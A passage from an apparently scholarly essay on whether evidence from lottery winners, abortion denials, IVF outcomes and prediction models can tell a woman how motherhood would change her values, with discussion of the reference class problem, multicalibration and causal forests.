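Nearly everyone who wins a lottery prize accepts it, so researchers can compare winners and losers directly, without the complier formula. The most famous study of this kind, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) by Philip Brickman and colleagues, lacked that advantage. It compared 22 people who had won large prizes in Illinois with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in a list of everyday events. People often cite the study as evidence that we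 get used to almost anything.

The study is too weak for that conclusion. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, 48 per cent of the winners approached did not take part. The researchers used the phone book to find controls from the same areas as the winners. These people had not necessarily bought a ticket, so chance alone did not decide who was in which group. The samples were also very small. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) converts the result into an effect per $100,000. Scaled up to the average prize of $1.18 million, the effect of winning on happiness could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.7 standard deviations, so although the study found no difference, it could easily have missed a large one.

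A small study can also mislead when it finds a difference. Lindqvist and colleagues examined an earlier Swedish study that reported a clear improvement in mental health from lottery prizes. If the true effect were as large as their own data allow, a study that imprecise would have only a 6.5 per cent chance of detecting it. Statistically significant results from such a study would overstate the effect nearly sevenfold on average, and about one in six would have the wrong sign.

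In their own, far larger study, they surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and received 3,362 replies, a response rate of 69 per cent. In one lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets but won no large prize in that draw. In another, scratch-card winners went on a television show where a second draw set the size of their prize, so the researchers compared people who had drawn different amounts under the same rules. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, and they found no evidence that prize size affected who replied. They also published their analysis plan before receiving the answers.

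An extra $100,000 in lottery winnings raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with personal finances rose by 0.067 standard deviations. The effects on happiness and mental health were 0.016 and 0.013 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. The gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading more than a decade after the win, which contradicts the claim that people adapt completely.

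Lindqvist and colleagues also compared these effects with the ordinary difference between richer and poorer people, treating each prize as if the winner had spread it over 20 years as income. The two were about the same size for life satisfaction, but for happiness and mental health the effect of the prize was about a third as large. Someone who predicted the benefits of money by comparing rich and poor Swedes would therefore be roughly right about satisfaction and about three times too optimistic about happiness. A researcher could not have told from survey answers alone which prediction to trust, and an AI system trained on them would have the same difficulty.

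None of the main outcomes measured what winners cared about. Lindqvist and colleagues summarise earlier work that found Swedish winners spent their prizes slowly and worked slightly less. Perhaps work had come to matter less to them, or they could now afford the free time they had always wanted.

### Women refused an abortion

A legal or medical deadline can make it nearly a matter of chance whether a woman has a child. American clinics limit how late in a pregnancy they will perform an abortion, and a woman a few days past the limit may be much like one a few days short of it. The Turnaway Study, led by Diana Greene Foster at the University of California, San Francisco, used these limits to compare women who received an abortion with women whom clinics had turned away. Its researchers recruited nearly 1,000 women at 30 clinics between 2008 and 2010 and interviewed them every six months for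 five years.

In *Women's Mental Health and Well-being 5 Years After Receiving or Being Denied an Abortion* (2017), Biggs and colleagues found that a week after the clinic visit, women who had been turned away were more anxious and less satisfied with their lives than women who had received an abortion. Within about a year the two groups were similar. Corinne Rocca and colleagues used the same interviews to study endorsement. After a week, about two-thirds of the women turned away still wished they could have had the abortion. That share fell to about one in eight soon after the birth and to 4 per cent after five years. But among the women who had an abortion, more than 95 per cent said five years later that it had been the right decision.

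This is close to the pattern that Harman described, in which people endorse whichever life they end up with, so it gives a pregnant woman no reason to choose one way or the other. (No longer wishing for an abortion is a weaker attitude than being glad, but the resemblance is clear.)

A clinic's limit does not divide women quite at random, because those who arrive late may have noticed the pregnancy later, had more trouble finding the money, or been less sure what they wanted. Fewer than four in ten of the eligible women agreed to take part. Some of those turned away had an abortion elsewhere or miscarried, and the researchers often analysed them separately from those who gave birth. This reintroduces some self-selection, because a woman who travels to another state for an abortion probably differs from one who does not. The researchers could have avoided this by keeping everyone the clinics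 had turned away in one group and applying the complier formula.

The study came close to asking about values when Upadhyay and colleagues asked the women, a week after the clinic visit, about their plans for the coming year. Those who had been turned away were much less likely to describe hopeful plans, such as finishing a course or finding a better job. But most of them had not yet given birth, and a woman can give up a plan for a year and still care about it.

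### When fertility treatment works or fails

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and transfer an embryo to the womb, provides another natural experiment. Among women of similar age and health, luck plays a large part in whether a first attempt leads to a birth. *Can Women Have Children and a Career?* (Lundborg, Plug and Rasmussen, 2017) compares Danish women whose first treatment succeeded with those whose first treatment failed. Having a child reduced women's earnings sharply at first, and the loss was still there years later. With more years of data, the same economists argued in *Is There Really a Child Penalty in the Long Run?* (2024) that the loss largely disappears eventually.

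Many women whose first attempt fails try again and succeed, so the compliers, who have a child only if the first attempt works, become a smaller share of the sample as the years pass. Earnings are also an indirect sign of what someone values. A mother who earns less may have lost interest in promotion, or she may want it as much as ever but have to leave work early.

*The Economics of Infertility* (2024), by Bögl and colleagues, covers outcomes closer to well-being. In Swedish records, lasting infertility harmed mental health and made couples more likely to separate. These effects do not measure what children add to people's lives, because a failed treatment is painful in itself. That breaks the assumption that chance affects mental health only through whether people have a child. The figures combine the effect of having no child with the effect of losing the hope of one, and a woman who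 stayed childless by choice would not suffer that loss.

### Which women, and which outcomes

The women in the IVF studies wanted a child enough to go through treatment for one. The women in the Turnaway Study wanted, at that point in their lives, not to have one. If people who want an experience tend to gain more from it, the first group's results are too favourable for an undecided woman and the second group's are too unfavourable. Levitt's coin-tossers are the closest match to the woman of 31, and they provide the least evidence about children. Averaging the three sets of results would not help her, because the effects may really differ between the groups. (The section on how far individual differences can be predicted takes up that variation.)

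The choice of outcomes is easier to fix. These studies mostly record satisfaction, mood or money, because surveys and government registers already contain them. Chance assignment would work just as well with a question about values. Lindqvist and colleagues, for example, could have asked the Swedish players to divide 100 points among the areas of life that mattered to them, as the quality-of-life interview described earlier does. Any systematic difference in priorities between large and small winners would then have been an effect of the money.

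### When the experience changes who is answering

Paul and Healy think that even a perfect experiment would fail when the experience is transformative. Their trial of an economics course, described in the first section, cannot show whether the course replaced the students' preferences or uncovered them. They add that a more careful design would not resolve this. Researchers could measure every student's selfishness beforehand and then randomise separately among the more and less selfish. This would give an average for each group, but the expected scores would still be the same whether the course replaced preferences or uncovered them.

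Paul and Healy's other argument concerns the control group. Suppose that after the participants in a trial enter the treatment room, an assistant replaces them with different people. Questioning the replacements wouldn't show researchers what the treatment did to the original participants. Paul and Healy think something similar would happen in a trial that turned randomly chosen students into vampires, because the bite would replace the students' human preferences.

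Paul and Healy argue that the treatment has replaced the core preferences and values that make up each student's psychological self, although she is still literally the same person. The control group matched the students when they entered the trial but no longer matches them afterwards, so Paul and Healy conclude that it cannot serve as the comparison the researchers intended. Comparing each student's later answers with her earlier ones also fails, because it assumes that one stable self gave both sets.

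The best reply is that a control group only has to show what the treated people would have been like without the treatment. It does not have to match them afterward. If it did, researchers could never study a treatment that worked, since patients cured by a drug no longer match those who took a placebo. Random assignment makes the control group a good guide on average, however much the treatment changes people, because what happens to the mothers in a trial does not affect how the childless women turn out. A mother in the trial is the same woman who might have stayed childless, and she was in the draw, unlike the newcomers at the side door, who might not resemble the control group even without treatment. Paul and Healy themselves accept that people persist through these changes, and that randomly assigning the economics course would reveal its average effect on selfishness. If motherhood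 replaced the values of the woman of 31, that change would be part of the effect she is asking about.

This reply preserves the prediction, but it does not show that a higher score means a better life. Suppose that in a perfect trial the mothers rated their lives at 7 and the childless women rated theirs at 6. If motherhood had replaced the mothers' values, they would be judging by their new standards, and the childless women by standards closer to the old ones. Motherhood would really have raised the women's ratings by a point, but the woman of 31 could not conclude from this that motherhood is better by the standards she holds now. The problem is smaller for outcomes that mean the same thing in both groups, such as weekly working hours.

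Paul and Healy are also right that one trial cannot show whether an experience replaced people's preferences or uncovered ones they already had, although further trials might narrow the possibilities. If the economics course only freed students to act on a selfishness they already had, students who had never taken it should also behave more selfishly when nobody can trace their choices to them. If they stayed generous in private, the case for replacement would be stronger. Motherhood would be much harder to test this way, because nobody knows what else might bring out a childless woman's hidden preferences.

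## Choosing the group of similar people

Even a flawless experiment produces a figure for a group, and the 31-year-old woman belongs to many groups. Suppose she is a lawyer and an only child, and that 60 per cent of all mothers come to care less about their careers, compared with 35 per cent of mothers who are lawyers and 80 per cent of mothers who were only children (these figures are invented). All three percentages can be correct, and she can't tell from the percentages alone which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose outcomes someone uses to assign a probability to an individual.

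### The narrowest class

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should stay at home if he goes by the statistics for the English, but sail to Madeira if he goes by those for people with consumption.

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who took probabilities to be long-run frequencies, wrote in 1949 that we can find the probability of a single event only after placing it in a class, and that the result depends on the class we choose. His rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If reliable figures exist for lawyers who were only children, the woman should use them instead of the figures for all lawyers.

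The rule does not help John Smith if nobody has figures for English people with consumption, because neither of his two classes lies inside the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives a modern example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99 per cent if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10 per cent with the scouts, and 33 per cent with the Canadians.

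These totals settle the question, though Roth and Tolbert don't mention it. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so one of the ten must be both a scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he must have paid. If eleven people had paid, he might or might not have paid.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative account of probability faces some version of this problem, not only those that equate probability with frequency. Someone who thinks of a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which evidence should determine how strong the belief should be. She can avoid the problem by allowing any degree of belief that is consistent with her others, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on the result.

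Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if all probabilities are conditional. There is then one probability that a mother will care less about her career given that she is a lawyer, another given that she was an only child, and no unconditional probability for her. He concedes that this does not show which of them to act on. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as something we construct and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. That may be right about the nature of probability, but the woman still has to choose between 35, 60 and 80 per cent. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that reinterpreting a probability does not tell a doctor which facts about the patient should count.

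### What a narrower group costs

Reichenbach's rule asks for reliable statistics, and narrowing a class makes its statistics less reliable. If the true rate in a group is p, and researchers question n of its members at random, the typical error in their estimate (the standard error) is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 people and 10 points with 25. With 25 people, an estimate anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent would be unsurprising.

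Matching people on more characteristics quickly shrinks the group. The table shows how many of 10,000 mothers still match the woman as each yes-or-no characteristic is added, assuming that each one halves the group.

| Characteristics matched | Mothers left | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 625 | 2 |
| 6 | 156 | 4 |
| 8 | 39 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 |

An AI system trained on far more accounts can match people on more characteristics, but if each characteristic halves the group, each doubling of the data allows only one more. Matching on 33 characteristics would reduce the world's population to about one person.

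A broad group that differs slightly from the person can therefore give a better forecast than a narrow group that matches her exactly. Suppose the true rate is 58 per cent among women like her and 50 per cent among all mothers. The broad figure is off by 8 points, while a figure based on 25 similar women will typically be off by about 10. The narrow group gives the better forecast only when it has more than about 40 members.

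She can also combine the two figures, which statisticians call partial pooling. The usual formula gives the narrow group a weight of

τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the narrow group's standard error, and τ is how far groups of this kind usually differ from the whole population. If τ is 5 points and SE is 10, the narrow group's weight is 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2. If 70 per cent of 25 similar mothers came to care less about their careers, compared with 50 per cent of all mothers, the combined estimate is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 per cent. This is usually more accurate than either figure alone. But someone still has to choose the broad group, and combining the 25 women with all lawyers instead of all mothers will give a different answer.

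### Moss on not knowing the odds

In Sarah Moss's childbirth example, described in the first section, half of all women call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Moss uses the example in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) to defend Paul against critics such as Harman, who think a woman can rely on parents' testimony. Moss replies that a woman who has this testimony may still not know even how likely she is to value motherhood.

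Her argument assumes that people can know both plain facts and probabilities. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Probabilistic Knowledge* gives the example of someone who knows that a restaurant is probably to the left without knowing that it is to the left. This knowledge is enough to make walking to the right irrational.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, explains the argument with an example about death rates. Suppose about 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year. A stranger who learns this does not know that Pettigrew's own chance of dying is 0.7 per cent, because Pettigrew is a 35-year-old man and the rate for such men may be quite different. Moss compares the stranger to a driver who stops in front of a real barn in a county full of fake ones. The driver correctly believes it is a barn but doesn't know it,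 because he could not have told it from a fake. Similarly, a woman who cannot rule out belonging to the 10 per cent group does not know that her chance is one half.

Moss also holds that a probability can be a reason for a choice only if the person knows it. If so, the woman cannot cite the one-half figure as her reason for having a child. The number of alternative groups she has to rule out depends on how much is at stake. Someone choosing between Vegemite and Marmite for the first time can rely on what other people think of the two spreads.

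Pettigrew thinks the argument shows that a woman who simply copies the figure lacks justification for believing it, as well as knowledge. Lacking knowledge alone might not stop her from relying on the figure, since people reasonably act on many beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Pettigrew imagines seeing Craig in a supermarket when he knows that Craig has an identical twin, Charlie, and that he cannot tell them apart. His belief that he is looking at Craig would be unjustified, even if it were true. A woman who knows that epidurals matter and still adopts 50 per cent without further thought makes the same mistake.

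Pettigrew's solution is for the woman to average over the groups she might belong to, weighting each by how likely she is to belong to it. Suppose a fifth of women decline an epidural. The rate among the rest must then be 60 per cent, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50. If she thinks she is as likely to decline as to accept, her estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 per cent. If she has no more reason to expect to decline than other women do, she should put her chance of declining at one in five, which makes 50 per cent a reasonable estimate even though she does not know which group she will be in.

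Pettigrew's own example is a decision about adopting a child. He supposes that 10 per cent of parents value being a parent at +10, 60 per cent at +3 and 30 per cent at −12. The average is −0.8, so if remaining childless counts as 0, these figures alone favour not adopting. But he is moderately anxious, and has reason to think the figures for anxious parents are different, though he does not know what they are. He argues that he can combine the overall figures with his tentative views about anxious parents, and that the result is justified even though he has not ruled anything out.

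Moss could reply that such an estimate is still not knowledge, because it may overlook a trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks this asks too much. By that standard, hardly anyone could know that it is at least 50 per cent likely to rain in the next ten minutes, because hardly anyone knows everything that affects the weather. The same problem arises for a doctor whose treatment for a serious illness cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial and made 2 per cent much worse. She cannot rule out that her patient belongs to a group in which it usually fails. If she may still prescribe it, the woman may also use well-considered odds about motherhood. Otherwise, Moss has found a difficulty with high-stakes decisions in general, rather than the special problem with transformative experience that Paul had in mind.

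I think Pettigrew has the stronger argument, but his solution needs some evidence about how the groups differ. Without it, an average can make a guess look like a finding, and the woman would do better to keep a range of probabilities. If her chance of valuing motherhood could be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent, and she would want a child only if it were above 40, the evidence permits either choice. Pettigrew notes that ordinary decision theory gives the same result as Moss's rule in such cases, provided the rule allows any choice that is best on at least one probability in the range.

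### Similar in which respects?

Similarities between people help with prediction only if they are related to the outcome being predicted. A mother who shares the woman's taste in books is a better guide than other mothers only if that taste is related to how motherhood affected her values. Pettigrew, in his adoption example, enjoys spending time with his nieces and nephew, but supposes that parents who enjoy being around children value parenthood much as other parents do. If so, narrowing his reference class to such parents would leave him with less data and no better prediction. Choosing a reference class therefore requires a claim about what affects the outcome, and that claim needs its own evidence.

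Surveys nearly always record age, sex and education, which makes them convenient but not necessarily informative. Roth and Tolbert describe how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington presented the historian John Hope Franklin with her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so race did carry some statistical information. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and a glance at Franklin's clothes would have told her much more. (A later section covers whether such an inference also wrongs the person.)

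Personality may be more informative than age or education, but if a survey measures it only after the birth, the results may reflect changes caused by parenthood. Matching on present values also requires answers that parents gave before the birth, as explained in the section on AI systems. Circumstances, such as a partner who gets up at night or a grandmother who lives nearby, can change. If the woman compares herself with mothers who had helpful partners, she is also predicting that her own partner will be helpful.

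Some relevant traits appear only after the experience. Suppose that 60 per cent of mothers bond with their baby in the first week, and that 90 per cent of them come to care less about their careers, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A chatbot could accurately tell the woman that mothers who bond quickly usually come to care less about their careers. But she can't yet know whether she will bond quickly, so she can only use the average for all mothers, which is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 per cent.

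According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of Moss's case is that with transformative experiences, it may not be obvious whether someone has a trait that puts her in a different reference class. An epidural is an easier case because the woman can make a plan and ask a midwife how often such plans change. To estimate how likely she is to bond quickly, she would need to find mothers who once resembled her, and so would face the reference class problem again. If the mothers in the data are representative, a hidden trait does not make the 70 per cent figure wrong, but the forecast is less informative than it would be if she could observe the trait.

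### When accurate models disagree

Developers of an AI system don't have to choose a single reference class, because they can require its predictions to fit many classes at once. Roth and Tolbert call a model consistent with a class if its average prediction for people in the class is close to the share of them who had the outcome. A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class in a chosen collection, which might include lawyers, people without siblings, and women over 35.

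Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration and a method for achieving it in 2018. A program searches for a class in which the predictions are too high or too low on average, shifts every prediction in that class by the average error, and repeats the search. Each shift reduces the model's average squared error. For example, if the predictions are 10 percentage points too high in a class with a fifth of the population, the reduction is 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the program eventually runs out of large corrections to make.

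Two multicalibrated models can still disagree about the same person. Suppose a population of mothers contains equal numbers of older women in cities, older women in the country, younger women in cities and younger women in the country. Half of the women in each age group, and half in each location, come to care less about their careers. Model A predicts an 80 per cent chance of this change for older women in cities and younger women in the country, and 20 per cent for everyone else. Model B predicts the reverse. Both models average 50 per cent for each age group and each location, so both are multicalibrated for those classes, yet their predictions differ by 60 percentage points for every woman. With only two characteristics, researchers could check every combination, but with 50 there would be far more combinations than people.

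Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, solve this by using the disagreement to define a new reference class. In the example, that class is all the women for whom A's prediction is higher than B's. A's predictions for them average 80 per cent and B's average 20, so at least one model must be wrong, and researchers can find out which by checking what happened to these women. If 70 per cent of them came to care less about their careers, researchers correct both models' predictions for them to 70. The rate among the remaining women must then be 30 per cent, so researchers correct both models' predictions for those women to 30. The models now agree about everyone, and both are more accurate.

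Computer scientists had worried that equally accurate models would make different predictions for large numbers of people, leaving no good reason to use one over another. Roth and colleagues show that, with enough data, developers can always improve at least one of two such models. They explain that disagreements arise in practice because developers usually search within one type of model, and a corrected model may be of a different type.

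Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would be enough for two models to agree within 5 percentage points for 95 per cent of people. This figure is only a rough guide to scale because it omits unspecified constant factors in their theorem. It also assumes that both models start with a squared error of 0.1 or less, which is already quite accurate, since predicting 50 per cent for everyone on an evenly split question gives 0.25. The German and British panels on happiness after a first birth, described earlier, together included only about 7,200 new parents.

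Models that agree can also be wrong. Roth and colleagues describe a place where it rains on half of all days. Each day might have a 50 per cent chance of rain, or God might have chosen the rainy days at random before time began. Nobody could tell which from weather records. Similarly, two models might both give the woman a 70 per cent chance of changing, whether every woman like her has that chance or 70 per cent of them are certain to change and the rest are certain not to.

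The person asking may also be one of the few about whom the models still disagree. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the 1 per cent of people about whom two models still disagree. They suggest that, with so few such cases, an institution could refer them to experts, or could use whichever prediction is more favourable to Kasey. This makes sense for parole or life insurance, but it isn't clear which prediction would be more favourable to a woman asking whether motherhood would make her less ambitious, and experts would have to choose a reference class too. She could put the same question to two AI systems. If their answers were far apart, she would have reason not to rely on either. Similar answers would be only mildly reassuring, because both systems may have learned from the same parents.

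Any guarantee that two models will agree also applies only to the population that supplied the data. If that population includes only parents, the models' predictions could match for nearly all of them and still differ for many childless women, with no records to check those predictions against.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) extends the method to models that predict Y1 minus Y0, the difference a child would make. Researchers can check such models only against average effects in groups, which they have to estimate by the methods in the last two sections.

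## How far individual differences can be predicted

A model that predicts Y1 minus Y0 for different kinds of people estimates a conditional average effect, which is the average effect among people who share a stated set of characteristics. Statisticians write it as

E[Y1 − Y0 | X = x]

E stands for the average, X for characteristics recorded before the experience, and x for one person's values of them, such as being 31, a lawyer and an only child. In the earlier population of 100, half the people would gain 2 points from parenthood and half would lose 1. If a question asked beforehand separated the two halves, the conditional average effects would be +2 and −1, and each person could learn which to expect. If nothing on record separated them, the best estimate for everyone would be +0.5, although nobody would gain half a point.

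### How a causal forest works

Researchers can compare effects in groups they choose in advance, such as women under and over 30, but they will miss differences that nobody thought to look for. A causal forest is a program that searches for the groups itself. It builds many trees, each as follows.

1. It draws part of the sample at random and splits it into two halves.
2. In the first half, it tries many ways of dividing people in two, such as by age or by whether they have a partner. It keeps the division that makes the estimated effects in the two groups differ most, then divides each group again, stopping before the groups become too small.
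3. It sorts the people in the second half into the same groups and uses only their answers to estimate the effect in each group.

To make a prediction for the 31-year-old woman, the forest finds her group in every tree and combines the results. People who often share her group count as similar to her, so the program in effect chooses a reference class based on the characteristics that best separate large effects from small ones.

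Without the second half, the search would mostly find differences due to chance. Suppose motherhood affects everyone equally and the program tries 200 divisions. The widest gap it finds may look large, but it will be due to chance. The people in the second half were not used to choose that division, so among them the gap between the two groups will be zero on average.

A single decision tree is easy to read, unlike a forest such as the one in *Generalized Random Forests* (2016), which has 100,000 trees. *Uncovering Sociological Effect Heterogeneity using Machine Learning* (2019) used a single tree to study how finishing college affects the share of time Americans spend in low-wage work. It estimated that finishing college reduced this share by 26 percentage points for people whose mothers had not finished high school, and by 33 points for those who had also grown up in a large family. The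 estimated reduction was 19 points for people with better-educated mothers but a lower family income.

A forest does not remove self-selection, so its data must still come from a trial or a natural experiment. *A Non-parametric Direct Learning Approach to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2024), for example, uses the sex of a couple's first two children as a natural experiment, because parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. Among 478,005 married American mothers in the 1980 census, the effect of a third child on whether the mother worked depended on her age, and older mothers were more likely to work after having one.

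### Checking the predicted differences

To check a forest, researchers can rank people by predicted effect, divide them into quarters, and measure the average effect in each quarter, preferably among people who were not in the forest's data. If the forest predicts a gain of 2 points for the top quarter and a loss of 1 for the bottom, but both gain about half a point, the predicted differences are noise. This happens in practice. *Exposure to worrisome topics can increase cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which researchers fitted a forest to each of several treatments and, after assessing the quality of the estimates, found differences between people for only one.

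A calibration test measures how much the real effect rises for each extra point the forest predicts. A coefficient of 1 means the predicted differences are the right size, and a coefficient of 0 means they don't track the real ones. *Estimating the Heterogeneous Causal Effects of Parent–Child Relationships among Chinese Children* reports a coefficient of 1.37, clearly above zero, so the differences between children were, if anything, larger than predicted. *A causal machine learning approach to disentangling the pressure-satisfaction pathways in depression* (2025) treats a non-significant result as a sign that the forest's pattern fits the data, but in the usual version of the test, such a result means only that the researchers have not shown any differences.

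The best recent evidence on who gains from parenthood separates only mothers from fathers, a much coarser division than a forest would make. Huebener and Odermatt used the partly random success of IVF to measure the effect of children on well-being. They found that mothers gained only in the short term while fathers' gains lasted longer, a difference that an average over both parents would have hidden. The result makes a lasting rise in well-being less likely for the woman of 31, at least if she resembles women who seek fertility treatment, but her forecast is the same as every other woman's. To make a more personal forecast, researchers would have to use the couples treated in one period to predict which of the couples treated later would gain, and then check those predictions.

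### How many gain and how many lose

Different changes in individuals can produce the same average, as the first section showed, so even a perfect trial and a perfect forest would leave individual effects open. The results do limit how many people can have gained or lost, though. Suppose a trial assigns an experience at random, and 60 per cent of people who have it are satisfied with their lives, compared with 50 per cent of those who don't. The average effect is a gain of 10 percentage points. The experience might have made 10 per cent of people satisfied and harmed nobody, but the same results could also arise if it changed the answers of nine people in ten:

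| Per 100 people | Satisfied either way | Satisfied only with the experience | Satisfied only without it | Dissatisfied either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people affected | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Most people affected | 10 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

In both rows, 60 people are satisfied if they have the experience and 50 if they don't. The trial therefore shows only that between 10 and 50 per cent of people gained and between 0 and 40 per cent lost. In general, if p1 is the share satisfied if they have the experience and p0 the share satisfied if they don't, the share who gained is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. The share who lost is the share who gained minus (p1 − p0). A larger trial would measure p1 and p0 more precisely, but would not narrow this range.

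Knowing more about people beforehand narrows the range of possible gains and losses. Suppose the people in a trial fall into two groups of equal size that can be told apart beforehand. In the first group, 90 per cent are satisfied with the experience and 40 per cent without it. In the second, the figures are 30 and 60 per cent. Overall, 60 per cent are satisfied with the experience and 50 per cent without it, and these figures alone would allow that nobody was harmed. The separate figures show that between 50 and 60 per cent of the first group must have gained, compared with at most 30 per cent of the second. Across both groups, between 25 and 45 per cent gained and between 15 and 35 per cent lost, so the experience must have harmed some people.

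If the woman of 31 belongs to the first group, she knows that at most one in ten people like her would end up less satisfied. Without further assumptions, the range narrows to a single figure only when everyone in a group would give the same answer with the experience, or everyone would give the same answer without it. Researchers can also get a single figure by assuming that the experience never makes anyone less satisfied, which would mean that exactly 10 per cent of people in the original trial gained. That assumption is hard to believe for parenthood, given how many parents say they would not have children again.

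### Predicting how a life turns out

Outcomes have proved hard to predict, though they are easier to study than effects because researchers eventually see whether a prediction was right. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues analysed surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, and described the predictive power of the usual models of well-being as limited.

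The best-known test of predictions about individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. Hundreds of researchers used data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes for the children and their families when the children were 15. The best entries were only modestly more accurate than a regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

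The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. They had more than 15,000 variables for 2,121 families and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. For each outcome, they scored the best-performing model on families whose data had not been used to train or choose it.

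Their measure of accuracy is R², which compares a model with simply predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error of predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03, which means the squared error was 3 per cent lower than it would be from predicting the average. The typical error is the square root of the squared error, so it was only about 1.5 per cent lower (1 − √0.97). If predicting the average is typically wrong by 2 points, a model with this score is typically wrong by about 1.97.

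| Outcomes | R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 484 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Median of those concerning only a parent | 0.11 | 6% |
| Median of the most predictable tenth | 0.35 | 19% |
| Most predictable (whether the child's parents were married to each other) | 0.63 | 39% |

For 31 per cent of outcomes, the winning model was no better than predicting the average. Complex models also added little to simple ones, with a median gain in R² of 0.01 over a one-variable regression. Some of the larger gains arose because the simple regression lacked an obvious predictor. For height at 15, the winning model did much better than a regression on the child's sex alone, but adding height at nine to that regression nearly closed the gap.

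Cantrell and colleagues note several limits to these results. The data come from one survey of children born in large American cities, which oversampled families with unmarried parents. They used standard methods and did not test newer ones, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data. A model tailored to a single outcome might predict it better, although the automated procedure did about as well as the Challenge's winners on the outcomes that both studies predicted. Predicting six years ahead is probably harder than predicting a few months ahead. In one respect the test was easier than real use, because the models learned from families of the same generation as the ones they predicted. An adviser telling a woman about 2041 has to learn from people who became mothers years ago.

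Composite scales were somewhat more predictable than single questions, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02, presumably because random variation in individual answers partly cancels out. The woman of 31 might therefore get a better forecast of how much she will care about work in general than of whether she will want a particular promotion. But even a good forecast of her life as a mother would cover only Y1, and nobody can calculate an R² for Y1 minus Y0.

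### Stated intentions against population records

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (*Births are difficult to predict*, 2026) tested whether much more data would improve predictions. They invited researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023, and 147 took part. One set of models used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, of whom 987 were available for training. The other used government registers covering about 6 million people, with records going back to the 1990s.

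They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (how many of the people predicted to have a child did so) with recall (how many of the people who had a child the model picked out):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Prediction | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best survey model | 0.76 |
| Stated intention to have a child, alone | 0.64 |
| Best register model | 0.59 |
| Basic demographic facts, from the survey | 0.25 |
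| Basic demographic facts, from the registers | 0.19 |

Part of the survey model's advantage came from its sample. Survey members with known outcomes were more likely to have had a child than people in the registers (22 per cent compared with 15), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored between 0.63 and 0.68, and the lower figure is statistically hard to distinguish from the register model's 0.59. Still, the register model made larger errors than the survey model when both predicted the same people. Fewer than a thousand questionnaires were at least as useful as records on 4 million people, largely because they asked whether people intended to have a child.

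A stated intention is a person's forecast about themselves, so testing models against intentions also compares learning from others with self-forecasting. Only 38 per cent of the survey models beat a regression on stated intentions. The best model, which also used intentions, was more accurate than intentions alone. Two strong models became much less accurate when the researchers removed the intention questions.

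People probably have an advantage in forecasting their actions that they would lack in forecasting their values, because they can act to make the forecast true. A woman who intends to have a child can stop using contraception, but expecting to still care about her career at 45 does much less to ensure that she will. The success of stated intentions in predicting behavior is therefore weak evidence that people know what they will come to value.

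Chance also limits any forecast of births. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and found that even a model with all the relevant facts would reach an F1 of only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey. They had good medical data on how often conception fails, but no comparable figures exist for how a child's temperament affects what a mother comes to care about, so it's unclear how accurate a forecast of her values could be.

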